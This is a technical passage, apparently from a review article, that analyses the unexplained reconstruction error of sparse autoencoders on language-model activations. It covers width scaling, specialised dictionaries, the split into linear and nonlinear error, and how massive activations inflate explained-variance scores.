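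The large evaluations that followed used other baselines. Karvonen and colleagues scale KL against ablation, which does not show whether a dictionary's errors are worse than other errors of the same length. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes part of the dictionary instead of the error, for example by freezing the encoder's weights at their random starting values. With about 160 latents active per token, these partly random dictionaries stayed competitive with fully trained ones on four measures. That result casts doubt on what the usual scores show about a dictionary's latents, but it gives no information about the direction of the error.

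The evidence against calling the errors pathological comes from GPT-2 small and autoencoders from 2024. The TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders that researchers now fit to larger models have different sparsity penalties and largely avoid shrinkage, so their errors could behave differently. Repeating the test on them would require a baseline suited to each model, because a single dominant direction can distort the covariance-matched baseline.

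## Larger and specialised dictionaries

The most obvious way to shrink the unexplained remainder is to train a dictionary with more latents. How well this works depends on what the remainder contains. Some of it may come from features the dictionary has not yet learned, which more latents and more training text should recover. The rest may be dense structure, spread over too many directions for a few latents to capture, or the result of faults in fitting, such as dead latents, which better training could fix without adding latents.

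### How the error falls with width

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders of increasing width on GPT-2 small and on a series of models built like GPT-4. The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. To compare widths fairly, the team tried to train each autoencoder until its error stopped falling, which estimates the lowest error the method can reach at that width.

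The fraction of variance unexplained followed a power law plus a constant:

FVU ≈ A · n^(−β) + c

Here n is the number of latents. Each time n doubles, the first term shrinks by the same proportion, while c stays constant. A, β and c all depend on the number of latents active per token. With 32 active latents, the published fit for GPT-4 gives a β of about 0.16 and a c of about 0.20. Each doubling of n then removes about 11% of the first term, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents.

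| Latents | Shrinking part | Constant | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

These values come from the fitted curve. The actual 16-million-latent autoencoder did worse than the curve predicts because the team did not have enough compute to finish training it.

The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could rebuild every activation perfectly and so would have no error floor. The constant may represent error that shrinks too slowly to notice. To see what such error might look like, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random Gaussian noise, which contains no features. The exponent β was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many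 latents at 0.26 and more than 30 million times as many at 0.04, so the error on noise would look almost constant over any practical range of widths.

The control shows that some unstructured noise in the activations would bend the curve as observed. Gao and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis that the activations contain such noise. A very long tail of rare features could also flatten the curve, because each extra latent would be active on fewer tokens than the last. The same ambiguity applies to the curve Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which flattens out at 18.6%.

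Slow improvement with width also appears outside OpenAI's models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents of 0.12 to 0.18 for autoencoders trained on embeddings of astronomy and machine learning abstracts. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text.

Two other results from Gao and colleagues suggest that the problem gets worse with scale. Larger language models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly with width. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, so wider dictionaries trained on fewer tokens per latent. They note that this can't continue indefinitely, because eventually each latent would have almost nothing to learn from.

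### The remainder measured in training compute

Splicing the 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, even though the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation.

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss about 12% higher, say 2.24 instead of 2.0. If erasing the residual stream raises the loss to 15, a spliced loss of 2.24 recovers about 98% of the loss. Because a large cut in compute raises the loss only slightly, the small gap that remains after splicing corresponds to a large difference in compute.

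The spliced GPT-4 and a weaker model could have the same average loss and fail on different text, so the 10% figure does not mean that the latents account for a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The measure also gives the dictionary credit for latents that nobody can explain. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' values with values predicted from short written patterns of tokens. The predicted values preserved more of the model's performance than explaining only pairs of adjacent tokens would, but such patterns can describe only simple latents.

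### Claude 3 Sonnet and the frequency of concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

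About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 12 million live latents, about 11 times as many. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary had about 15 million live ones, which suggests that many of the dead latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary resulted from the training method.

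Some latents may count as dead only because they are rare. Both teams called a latent dead if it didn't activate for 10 million tokens. A working latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be counted as dead about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues also train inactive latents to model part of the reconstruction error, so they describe one activation in 10 million tokens as roughly the minimum frequency for a latent.

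Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's chance of having a latent depended on how often it occurred in the text. According to the summary in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion latents to be captured reliably. If that proportion holds, 12 million live latents would reliably cover concepts that occur at least once in about 12 million tokens. The amount of text also limits coverage, because a once-in-a-billion concept would occur only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest run.

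### The argument that the rarest features may be out of reach

Chris Olah set out the pessimistic case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal research notes. The 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. This would imply at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, most of them much rarer. He suspected that the network might also have many features for memorised pieces of text. He thought that, without a far more efficient method, it might be effectively impossible to extract features below some frequency, and that these could be the vast majority of features.

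The weakest step is the assumption that each thing Claude knows has its own feature. The network might represent an intersection by combining the features for its two streets. A dictionary with latents for the streets would then not need one for the intersection. Counting what a model knows therefore gives only a rough idea of how many features it has.

Olah's argument also concerns the number of features, not how much variance they explain. If a network had a billion features that each occurred once in a billion tokens, on average only one would be active per token, compared with up to 300 latents in Anthropic's dictionaries. Unless these features were unusually strong or far more numerous, they could not account for much of the missing variance. Olah considers them less important because they are rare, but a rare feature for a dangerous behaviour could matter more to an auditor than all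 the common ones.

### Dictionaries trained on one subject

A specialised dictionary is trained on text in which otherwise rare features are common, which makes them easier to learn. A disease that appears once in 10 million tokens of web text might appear every few thousand tokens in medical exam questions.

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared these with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google DeepMind had trained on general text. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and degraded the models less when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. The two kinds of dictionary had matched capacity, so the gain suggests that part of what the general dictionaries left unexplained in medical text consisted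 of features that a dictionary can learn.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the remainder, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. They used a method from Engels and colleagues that tries to predict the remainder from the activation with a linear map. A predictable remainder suggests missing features. The map predicted less of the remainder for the medical dictionaries than for the general ones, which again suggests that the general dictionaries had left out learnable features. But the variance that neither the dictionary nor the map explained was higher for the medical dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues describe this unexplained variance as smaller, which contradicts their own measure.

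The size of their gain is also uncertain. They trained on 49 million of about 50 million tokens and describe no separate test set. About 94% of the examples were multiple-choice questions from a single collection, so part of the gain may come from learning the format of these questions. The results don't support the team's larger claim that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires.

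Muhamed and colleagues ran a smaller but better-controlled experiment. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, an earlier model, and a small sample of physics papers. They used a search tool to find similar passages in a collection of web text, about 14 million tokens in all, and continued training the dictionary on them. As a control, they continued training the original dictionary on the whole web collection. On physics papers that neither version had seen, the specialised version damaged the model's performance less when spliced in, with the same number of active latents. Its latents also covered more of the rare words in those papers.

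They then used dictionaries to remove a gender bias from a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. Its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They deleted the latents that carried gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with the general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after the deletion, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised dictionary gave almost no advantage.

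A variant of this experiment gives clearer evidence about missing latents. The team kept only 4,096 of the general dictionary's 32,768 latents, which guaranteed that many useful ones were missing. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. Training the reduced dictionary further on text similar to the biographies raised accuracy to 78.8%, or 88.5% with a retrained classifier. A small dictionary can therefore do well on a narrow task if it has the right latents.

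Muhamed and colleagues also changed how training treats rare errors. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a feature that is almost never active has almost no influence. Their alternative minimises a tilted average:

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(t·L))

In the tilted average, L is the error on one example and t sets how much the largest errors count. For errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted average is about 3.7 at t = 1 and close to 5 when t is very large. In a tiny language model, using the tilted average lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error.

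These experiments weaken Olah's conclusion for subjects that researchers can name in advance. They help less with a complete audit, because the method starts from examples of what the researcher is looking for. Someone who does not suspect that a model has a particular rare feature would have no reason to collect text about it.

### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause of the remainder should respond to a different change. Recomputing the strengths of the active latents, without changing the dictionary, should correct some fitting faults. Adding latents or using better-chosen text should recover missing features. Dense structure should respond mainly to a larger number of active latents.

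Gao and colleagues kept the same active latents on each token and solved for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. This noticeably lowered both the reconstruction error and the loss after splicing, especially for ReLU autoencoders, which suffer from shrinkage. Part of the remainder therefore lies along the directions of latents that are already active.

The evidence for dense structure is more mixed. In GPT-2 small, the most frequently active latents tracked token position. One was active on about 40% of tokens and another on about 35%, and both appeared likely to be active more often without the TopK limit. With 512 active latents in a 768-dimensional space, many latents became dense and extra width helped much less. Allowing more active latents also gives the autoencoder more freedom to fit anything, so the resulting drop in error is weak evidence that the missing part was dense.

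The specialised dictionaries give the best evidence for missing features, because training on text chosen for its subject improved reconstruction without adding latents. Muhamed and colleagues' control also rules out the explanation that further training on any text would have improved reconstruction as much.

Newer suites provide dictionaries for more models, but they do not show how much each cause contributes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

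He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents with the same number active. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably. At one early layer, the wider dictionary also explained unusually little variance. The researchers suspect that the wider dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces and were harder to train. A wider dictionary could always copy the narrower one and leave its other latents unused, so if it explains less variance with the same number of active latents, the training must be at fault.

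## Splitting the remainder into linear and nonlinear parts

Wider dictionaries leave less of an activation unexplained, but the error falls more and more slowly, and the fitted curves flatten out above zero. Engels and colleagues tested how much of this error a linear function of the original activation could predict, and found that it predicted about half on average. They suggest that the predictable part consists largely of features the dictionary has not learned yet, and that the unpredictable part mostly does not. The evidence for the second suggestion is weaker, because a missing feature that overlaps with others can also end up in the unpredictable part.

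### Predicting the remainder from the activation

The team tested 329 dictionaries, taken from Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and from Llama Scope, a similar public collection, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because dictionaries rebuild early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations at each layer. They fitted each formula to a random 150,000 of these and scored it on the rest. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a formula with one weight per number has about 40 examples for each weight and cannot memorise them. But the team split the data by token rather than by passage, so most test tokens came from passages that also supplied fitting tokens. The scores might be somewhat lower on new text.

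The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. The simplest formula predicts the squared length of the remainder e from the activation x:

‖e‖² ≈ p · x + q

Here p is a fixed vector of weights and q is a constant. R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 for most dictionaries, but lower in the first and last few layers. In the first few layers, the token was a better predictor than the activation. In later layers, the token, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss were all much weaker predictors.

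If an activation is a sum of features at right angles, its squared length is the sum of their squared strengths, which a weighted sum of the strengths can predict. For example, if a feature always has strength 4 when it is present, its squared strength is 16 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. That is always four times its strength, so a weight of 4 predicts it exactly. Real strengths vary and real directions overlap, so the prediction is only approximate. Engels and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the remainder consists largely of sparse, nearly orthogonal features that the dictionary lacks.

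A second formula predicts the whole remainder, direction included:

e ≈ Bx + v

B is a square matrix and v is a constant vector. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider dictionaries and for dictionaries with more active latents.

The map predicted more than the shrinkage in Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it had only been undoing shrinkage, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine close to 1, but the cosine was around 0.5.

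These scores are averages over the coordinates of the remainder, and each coordinate counts equally however much it varies. Suppose a remainder has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the map predicts 10% of the variance of the first and 90% of the variance of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the map predicts only 18% of the total variance. The average could also understate the share of variance predicted. The often-quoted finding that about half of the remainder is linearly predictable therefore does not mean that half of its variance is, and the figure would change if someone measured the same activations along different axes.

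The third formula compares two dictionaries on the same token:

‖e_wide‖² ≈ r‖e_narrow‖²

With only the multiplier r to fit, it predicted the wider dictionary's error well for pairs of layer-20 dictionaries, though less well when the widths were further apart. So small and large dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. A researcher could use this to predict where a large dictionary will fail before training it.

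### What a linear map can and cannot recover

A linear map can predict the remainder when the dictionary has missed a feature. For example, if an activation contains two features at right angles and the dictionary has a latent for only one, the remainder is the other feature's contribution. The map can recover it exactly by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction.

Mistakes in a feature's strength are harder to predict. Suppose a feature usually has strength 0 and otherwise has strength 0.5 or 3, and its JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1. The latent outputs 0 for the weak activation and reproduces the strong one. The remainder is 0, 0.5 and 0 for strengths of 0, 0.5 and 3, and no straight line passes through those three points.

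Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx + v, the linear error and the rest, e − (Bx + v), the nonlinear error. Here "nonlinear" means only that this map, fitted to these activations, did not predict that part. Random noise would count as nonlinear error, and so would a quantity that is a linear function of some earlier layer but not of x.

The nonlinear FVU measures what is left of the activation after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

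nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx + v)

The team explained the split with a model of what an activation contains. Some of it is a sparse sum of features, as in the usual picture, and the rest is a dense component that no short list of directions can express. If the dictionary has learned only the most common features, and learned them imperfectly, the remainder is

e = Σ fᵢdᵢ (missing features) + Σ (fᵢdᵢ − zᵢd̂ᵢ) (learned features) + dense component

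Here zᵢ and d̂ᵢ are the strength and direction that the dictionary gives to a feature whose true strength and direction are fᵢ and dᵢ. The team calls the middle sum introduced error because the dictionary creates it. They hypothesised that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. Introduced error was central to an earlier version of the paper. In the journal version, published in April 2025, they moved the hypothesis to an appendix and noted that readers don't need it to understand the experiments.

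### How the two parts change with width

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider with about the same number of active latents. The total FVU fell over the same range. With about 60 active latents per token and W latents in the dictionary, the published fit is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

The nonlinear part has a fitted level of 0.122. The table divides each total into this part, the term that shrinks with width, and the linear error that the fit predicts would remain at any width (0.186 − 0.122).

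| Latents | Total FVU | Shrinking linear error | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,000 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

The nonlinear FVU stays flat because the map misses a larger share of a smaller remainder as the dictionary widens. On these figures, it misses about 39% of a remainder of 0.31 at 16,000 latents and about 56% of a remainder of 0.22 at 1 million, which is about 0.12 in both cases. This would follow from the team's hypothesis that when a dictionary learns a new feature, it removes something the map could already read from x, so the reduction comes out of the linear part. In a sample of 100 individual tokens, the linear error also shrank with width, while the nonlinear error mostly did not.

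By this fit, halving the shrinking term requires about nine times as many latents, and reaching a total FVU of 0.20 would require about 16 million. The widest dictionary tested had about 1 million latents and an FVU of about 0.22, so the asymptote of 0.186 and the flat line at 0.122 are extrapolations for wider dictionaries. The fit has three free parameters and is based on seven widths, and the dictionaries' L0 values are only approximately equal.

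The formula 0.122 + 0.875 · W^(−0.16) stays within 0.005 of the published curve between 16,000 and 1 million latents, yet it levels off exactly at the nonlinear part, leaving no lasting linear error. At a billion latents the formula gives about 0.15 and the published curve about 0.19, but nobody has a dictionary that large to check. The finding that some linear error would survive any amount of widening is therefore less secure than the finding that the nonlinear part was flat across the widths tested.

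The flatness was found at middle layers. The main text's sweeps over width and sparsity use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, because Gemma Scope has the most dictionaries there. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but those layers have too few dictionaries to be sure. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer, too few for a sweep. In the main sweeps, allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part at every layer tested.

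### Tests of whether the parts differ

A split like this is always possible, so Engels and colleagues looked for signs that the two parts differ in kind. They first tried to predict the squared length of each part from the activation, using all 329 dictionaries. The activation's own squared length was almost perfectly predictable, and the nonlinear error's was notably less predictable than the linear error's. A sum of nearly orthogonal features can give a high prediction score, as in the example with strength 4, so the nonlinear error's lower score suggests that it is not such a sum. This is weak evidence, because features whose strengths vary a lot, or whose directions overlap, would also lower the score.

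They then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from a layer-20 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. They describe the linear and nonlinear parts of that error as about equal in size. They trained the new dictionaries on about 100 million tokens, until the error stopped falling. The dictionary for the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error.

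To see whether the new latents meant anything, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it most, and use only that explanation to predict whether the latent would fire on other text. They tested 1,000 random latents from each dictionary, with test examples drawn from every level of activation. The latents trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher at all levels.

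These differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small. If the nonlinear error contained hardly any features, a new dictionary should have done much worse on it than on the linear error. Instead it explained 41% of the variance, and its latents were nearly as easy to describe. This could happen even if the nonlinear error contains few new features, because an error in the strength of a learned feature still has that feature's direction. Some latents in the new dictionary may therefore be copies of old ones, which the comparison would count as interpretable even though they are not new. Checking how many of the new directions match old ones would help settle this.

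Finally, the researchers tested whether both parts matter to the model. They replaced x with the reconstruction plus only the linear error, or plus only the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the increase in loss caused by the plain reconstruction each one removed. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, measured by either its length or the variance it accounted for, though the linear error may have removed slightly more than its share. Omitting the nonlinear error therefore makes the model's predictions worse, by about as much as omitting a linear error of similar size.

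However, recovering loss does not show that the nonlinear error carries information. Later layers were trained on real activations, so removing part of an activation may disrupt them even if that part had no meaning. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post about the remainder's role in a grammar task, raised this possibility and suggested repeating the post's experiments on the linear and nonlinear errors separately. If only the nonlinear error mattered, it might just keep the reconstruction looking like a normal activation. If the linear error mattered, it might hold features that occupy several dimensions at low strength. A dictionary would gain little from learning such features, because each one would use up several latents and improve the reconstruction very little.

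The post's author found the first idea plausible but pointed out that copying the remainder from another prompt pushed the model towards the verb form that suited that prompt, which padding should not do. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker. Neither had yet run the split experiment.

There is also some evidence that part of the harm arises because later layers are not adapted to the reconstruction. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) describes freezing a dictionary, splicing it into a model and training the surrounding layers to match the original model's predictions. This reduced the extra loss from splicing by 30 to 55%, but the retrained layers may also have learned to recompute what the dictionary had dropped.

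### Does nonlinear error hold fewer missing features?

The inference that nonlinear error contains few missing features is justified only if a linear map can read missing features from x accurately. A linear map does this perfectly in the example with two features at right angles. But the features in a language model probably overlap, and then a linear map can fail badly.

Suppose two rare, independent features with equal variance share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂. The dictionary has a latent for f₁ but none for f₂. Except on the rare tokens where both are present, it reconstructs f₁ correctly and leaves only the missing feature, −f₂, as the remainder. Yet the best linear prediction of −f₂ from x explains only half of its variance, because the same line must also fit tokens where x is positive and the remainder is zero. The split would therefore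 count half of the missing feature's variance as nonlinear error.

This case is extreme, but the general problem is well known in the theory of superposition. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features to recover every combination of them, while a method that searches for a sparse solution can do so with a width roughly linear in that number. A real model does not need every combination, so we cannot infer from this result how badly the map does on Gemma, but it suggests that some loss is normal.

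Engels and colleagues ran into this problem in their own simulations. In one, they built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time, and removed some of the directions to mimic a dictionary that hadn't learned them. They added no noise and no mistakes in the learned features, so a clean split would have given no nonlinear error at any width. But the map recovered less of the activation when an intermediate number of directions was missing than when few or many were, so the missing features did produce nonlinear error.

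The researchers give more weight to another simulation that used real latents. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as activations, so they knew every feature in them, and passed them back through the dictionary. They deleted latents to imitate missing features, and added random noise to the activations to imitate a dense component and to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. The method's estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstruction. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other noise (0.14 and 0.10). The researchers had some reason to prefer this simulation, since other work had found that random directions behave differently from real latents.

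But this simulation was an easy case for the method. It used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, while the real activations may contain many more features in the same number of dimensions, with more overlap between them. The added error was also independent random noise, which no map could predict. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect unpredictable error, but not whether a dictionary's real errors are unpredictable.

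A short piece of algebra also shows what the split measures. Let A(x) be the best prediction of the reconstruction SAE(x) that a linear map with a constant can make from x. The remainder is x − SAE(x), and x predicts itself perfectly, so the best prediction of the remainder is x − A(x). Subtracting that from the remainder gives

nonlinear error = A(x) − SAE(x)

The nonlinear error is therefore the difference between the dictionary's output and the closest linear approximation of that output. This is exact on the activations used for fitting and approximate on others. A low nonlinear error does not mean that the dictionary is good. A useless dictionary that always returned the mean activation would have a total FVU of 1 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.

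The identity makes it more plausible that the dictionary introduces the nonlinear error, since this error comes from the dictionary's thresholds and choices. It also shows why we can't infer what the network contains from the size of the error. In the example with opposite features, the dictionary's output departs from a straight line because the dictionary omits f₂, so that part of the nonlinear error comes from a missing feature.

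The best evidence for the team's reading is that the nonlinear error at layer 20 hardly changed between 16,000 and 1 million latents, even though the dictionary learned many more features. If missing features had supplied much of that error, it should have fallen, unless new mistakes made up the difference. The team is probably right that nonlinear error at that layer holds a smaller share of unlearned features than linear error does. But this doesn't show that it holds few of them, and it may hold more at the layers where it fell with width.

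### Better choices from the same dictionary

If a dictionary introduces errors, using it better might remove some of them. An encoder sets all the latents' strengths in a single pass, and each latent switches on or off without information about which others are on. If two latents have similar directions, both may fire for one feature, and the reconstruction will overshoot.

Inference-time optimisation replaces the encoder with a search on each token and keeps the dictionary's directions fixed. The team used gradient pursuit, which Lewis Smith had already tried on dictionaries for a small one-layer model. It starts with no latents active and repeatedly adds the one whose direction best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. After each addition, it adjusts the strengths of all the chosen latents together to reduce the error. The search stopped when it had as many active latents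 as the encoder had used on that token, so the two were compared at the same sparsity. This goes further than the refitting that Gao and colleagues tried, which changed the strengths but kept the encoder's choice of latents.

Engels and colleagues report that pursuit cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted curve became

FVU = 0.136 + 2.342 · W^(−0.272)

On these curves the gain grows with width, from about 0.01 at 16,000 latents to about 0.03 at 1 million. The nonlinear part fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117. That drop is more than half of the gain at 16,000 latents but only about a sixth of the gain at 1 million, so the linear error accounts for most of the improvement only in the wider dictionaries. The researchers suggest that the search corrects easy linear faults such as shrinkage.

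The asymptote fell from 0.186 to 0.136, much further than the nonlinear level did. By the published fits, the lasting linear error would shrink from 0.064 to about 0.019 without any change to the dictionary's directions. Much of the minimum error that seemed to be set by the network may therefore have come from a fault in how the encoder used the dictionary. The alternative curve above shows that the asymptotes are too uncertain to rely on the exact figures, but the drop is another reason not to read 18.6% as a fixed amount of structure that sparse dictionaries cannot capture.

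Pursuit also suggests that only a small part of the nonlinear error comes from the encoder, which leaves the directions and the limit on active latents as the likely sources. The limit is a plausible source because the nonlinear FVU falls when L0 rises. But the search is greedy and can settle on a poor set of latents, and Google DeepMind had trained the directions to work with the original encoder. A better search, or directions trained for it, might remove more of the error.

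### Predictions from earlier layers

The other attempt used the fact that, in Gemma 2, the residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP components. Gemma Scope has a dictionary for each of these places. The researchers used a linear map to predict the remainder after layer 20 from the reconstructions of the three earlier components, whose dictionaries each had 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. Each component predicted 6 to 10% of the variance in the remainder and 4 to 14% of the variance in its nonlinear part.

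These shares are small, but they could help researchers who draw circuit diagrams trace some influence back to earlier latents that have descriptions, instead of to an error node. They also help clarify the term "nonlinear", because some of the remainder that no linear map could predict from the activation was linearly predictable from the dictionaries' earlier outputs.

The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error. The paper warns that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of SAE(x). The identity above strengthens the warning, since the nonlinear error is A(x) − SAE(x) and a map that receives SAE(x) as its input already has one of the two terms.

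### A dense channel beside the dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues trained medical dictionaries that had a smaller total error than the general ones but a higher nonlinear FVU. The nonlinear FVU is therefore not a constant of the model and layer, even when it looks flat across widths. This fits the view that the split measures the dictionary's behaviour rather than a fixed amount of structure in the network that dictionaries cannot capture.

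Some of the linear error may be dense structure that no sparse dictionary should try to learn. Engels hypothesises in the thesis that dictionaries consistently miss some subspaces, meaning groups of directions, because the features there are inherently dense. The thesis also shows that models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, which a single direction can't capture because a circle takes at least two dimensions. This is a separate finding and doesn't show what the missed subspaces contain.

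Engels and colleagues proposed giving future dictionaries a dense side channel, and Deng, Jin and colleagues built one in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They add a low-dimensional linear map alongside an ordinary sparse autoencoder to absorb dense structure so that the latents do not have to. They hypothesize that activations contain a dense component that matters to the model's computation, and that trying to fit it sparsely produces many of the latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

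A channel like this can account for part of the linear error, since it is a restricted version of the map B that predicts that error. Its output is a mixture that nobody has described, so it would reduce the measured remainder by more than it reduces the unexplained part of the computation. The small number of dimensions helps, because a researcher can study ten unlabelled directions more easily than 3,584. But FVU alone is not enough to compare a dictionary that has a dense channel with one that doesn't. A fair comparison would also report how much of the reconstruction comes through the channel.

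## High explained variance can hide a large remainder

One direction can carry so much of a layer's variance that a dictionary scores almost perfectly by reconstructing that direction well and everything else only moderately well. Delisle and Tan measured this effect in ten language models by training TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents on Wikipedia text, usually at the middle layer. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

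### Massive activations

The dominant direction comes from a few extreme values in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, they occur in only two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change between texts. They act as constant offsets that the model depends on, and they cause later tokens to attend strongly to the tokens that carry them.

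*House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations arise after several early layers and shrink near the last one, so middle layers are the most affected. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one MLP layer, whose output becomes massive once a single coordinate of its input passes a certain value. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's activation then becomes nearly the same for every text.

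Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme tokens can account for almost all of it. If a fraction p of tokens have a component of size M along one direction and the others have almost none, the variance along that direction is p(1 − p)M². About 1.4% of the GPT-2 tokens in Delisle and Tan's sample have very long activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) shows lengths of about 3,000 for first tokens near the same layer. Together these give a variance of about 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or 124,000. Delisle and Tan's error figures imply a variance of about 4,000 in all the other directions combined. By this rough estimate, the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance, close to the 96.85% that Delisle and Tan measured directly.

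Delisle and Tan call this direction PC1 (first principal component), the one along which the activations vary most. It accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they tested. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions a representation uses, would be close to 1 for GPT-2 at this layer.

### The score outside the dominant direction

Each activation splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The same is true of the remainder. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the total FVU is therefore a weighted average:

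total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

The dictionaries rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of their total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

For GPT-2, w₁ is 0.9685 and the total FVU is 0.00443, so the FVU outside PC1 is 0.00443 ÷ 0.0315, or about 14%. Delisle and Tan also measured it directly, and the formula's result was within 0.2% of the measured value in every model. The result is sensitive to rounding because the divisor is small. With w₁ rounded to 0.97 and the total FVU to 0.004, it is 13%.

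| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
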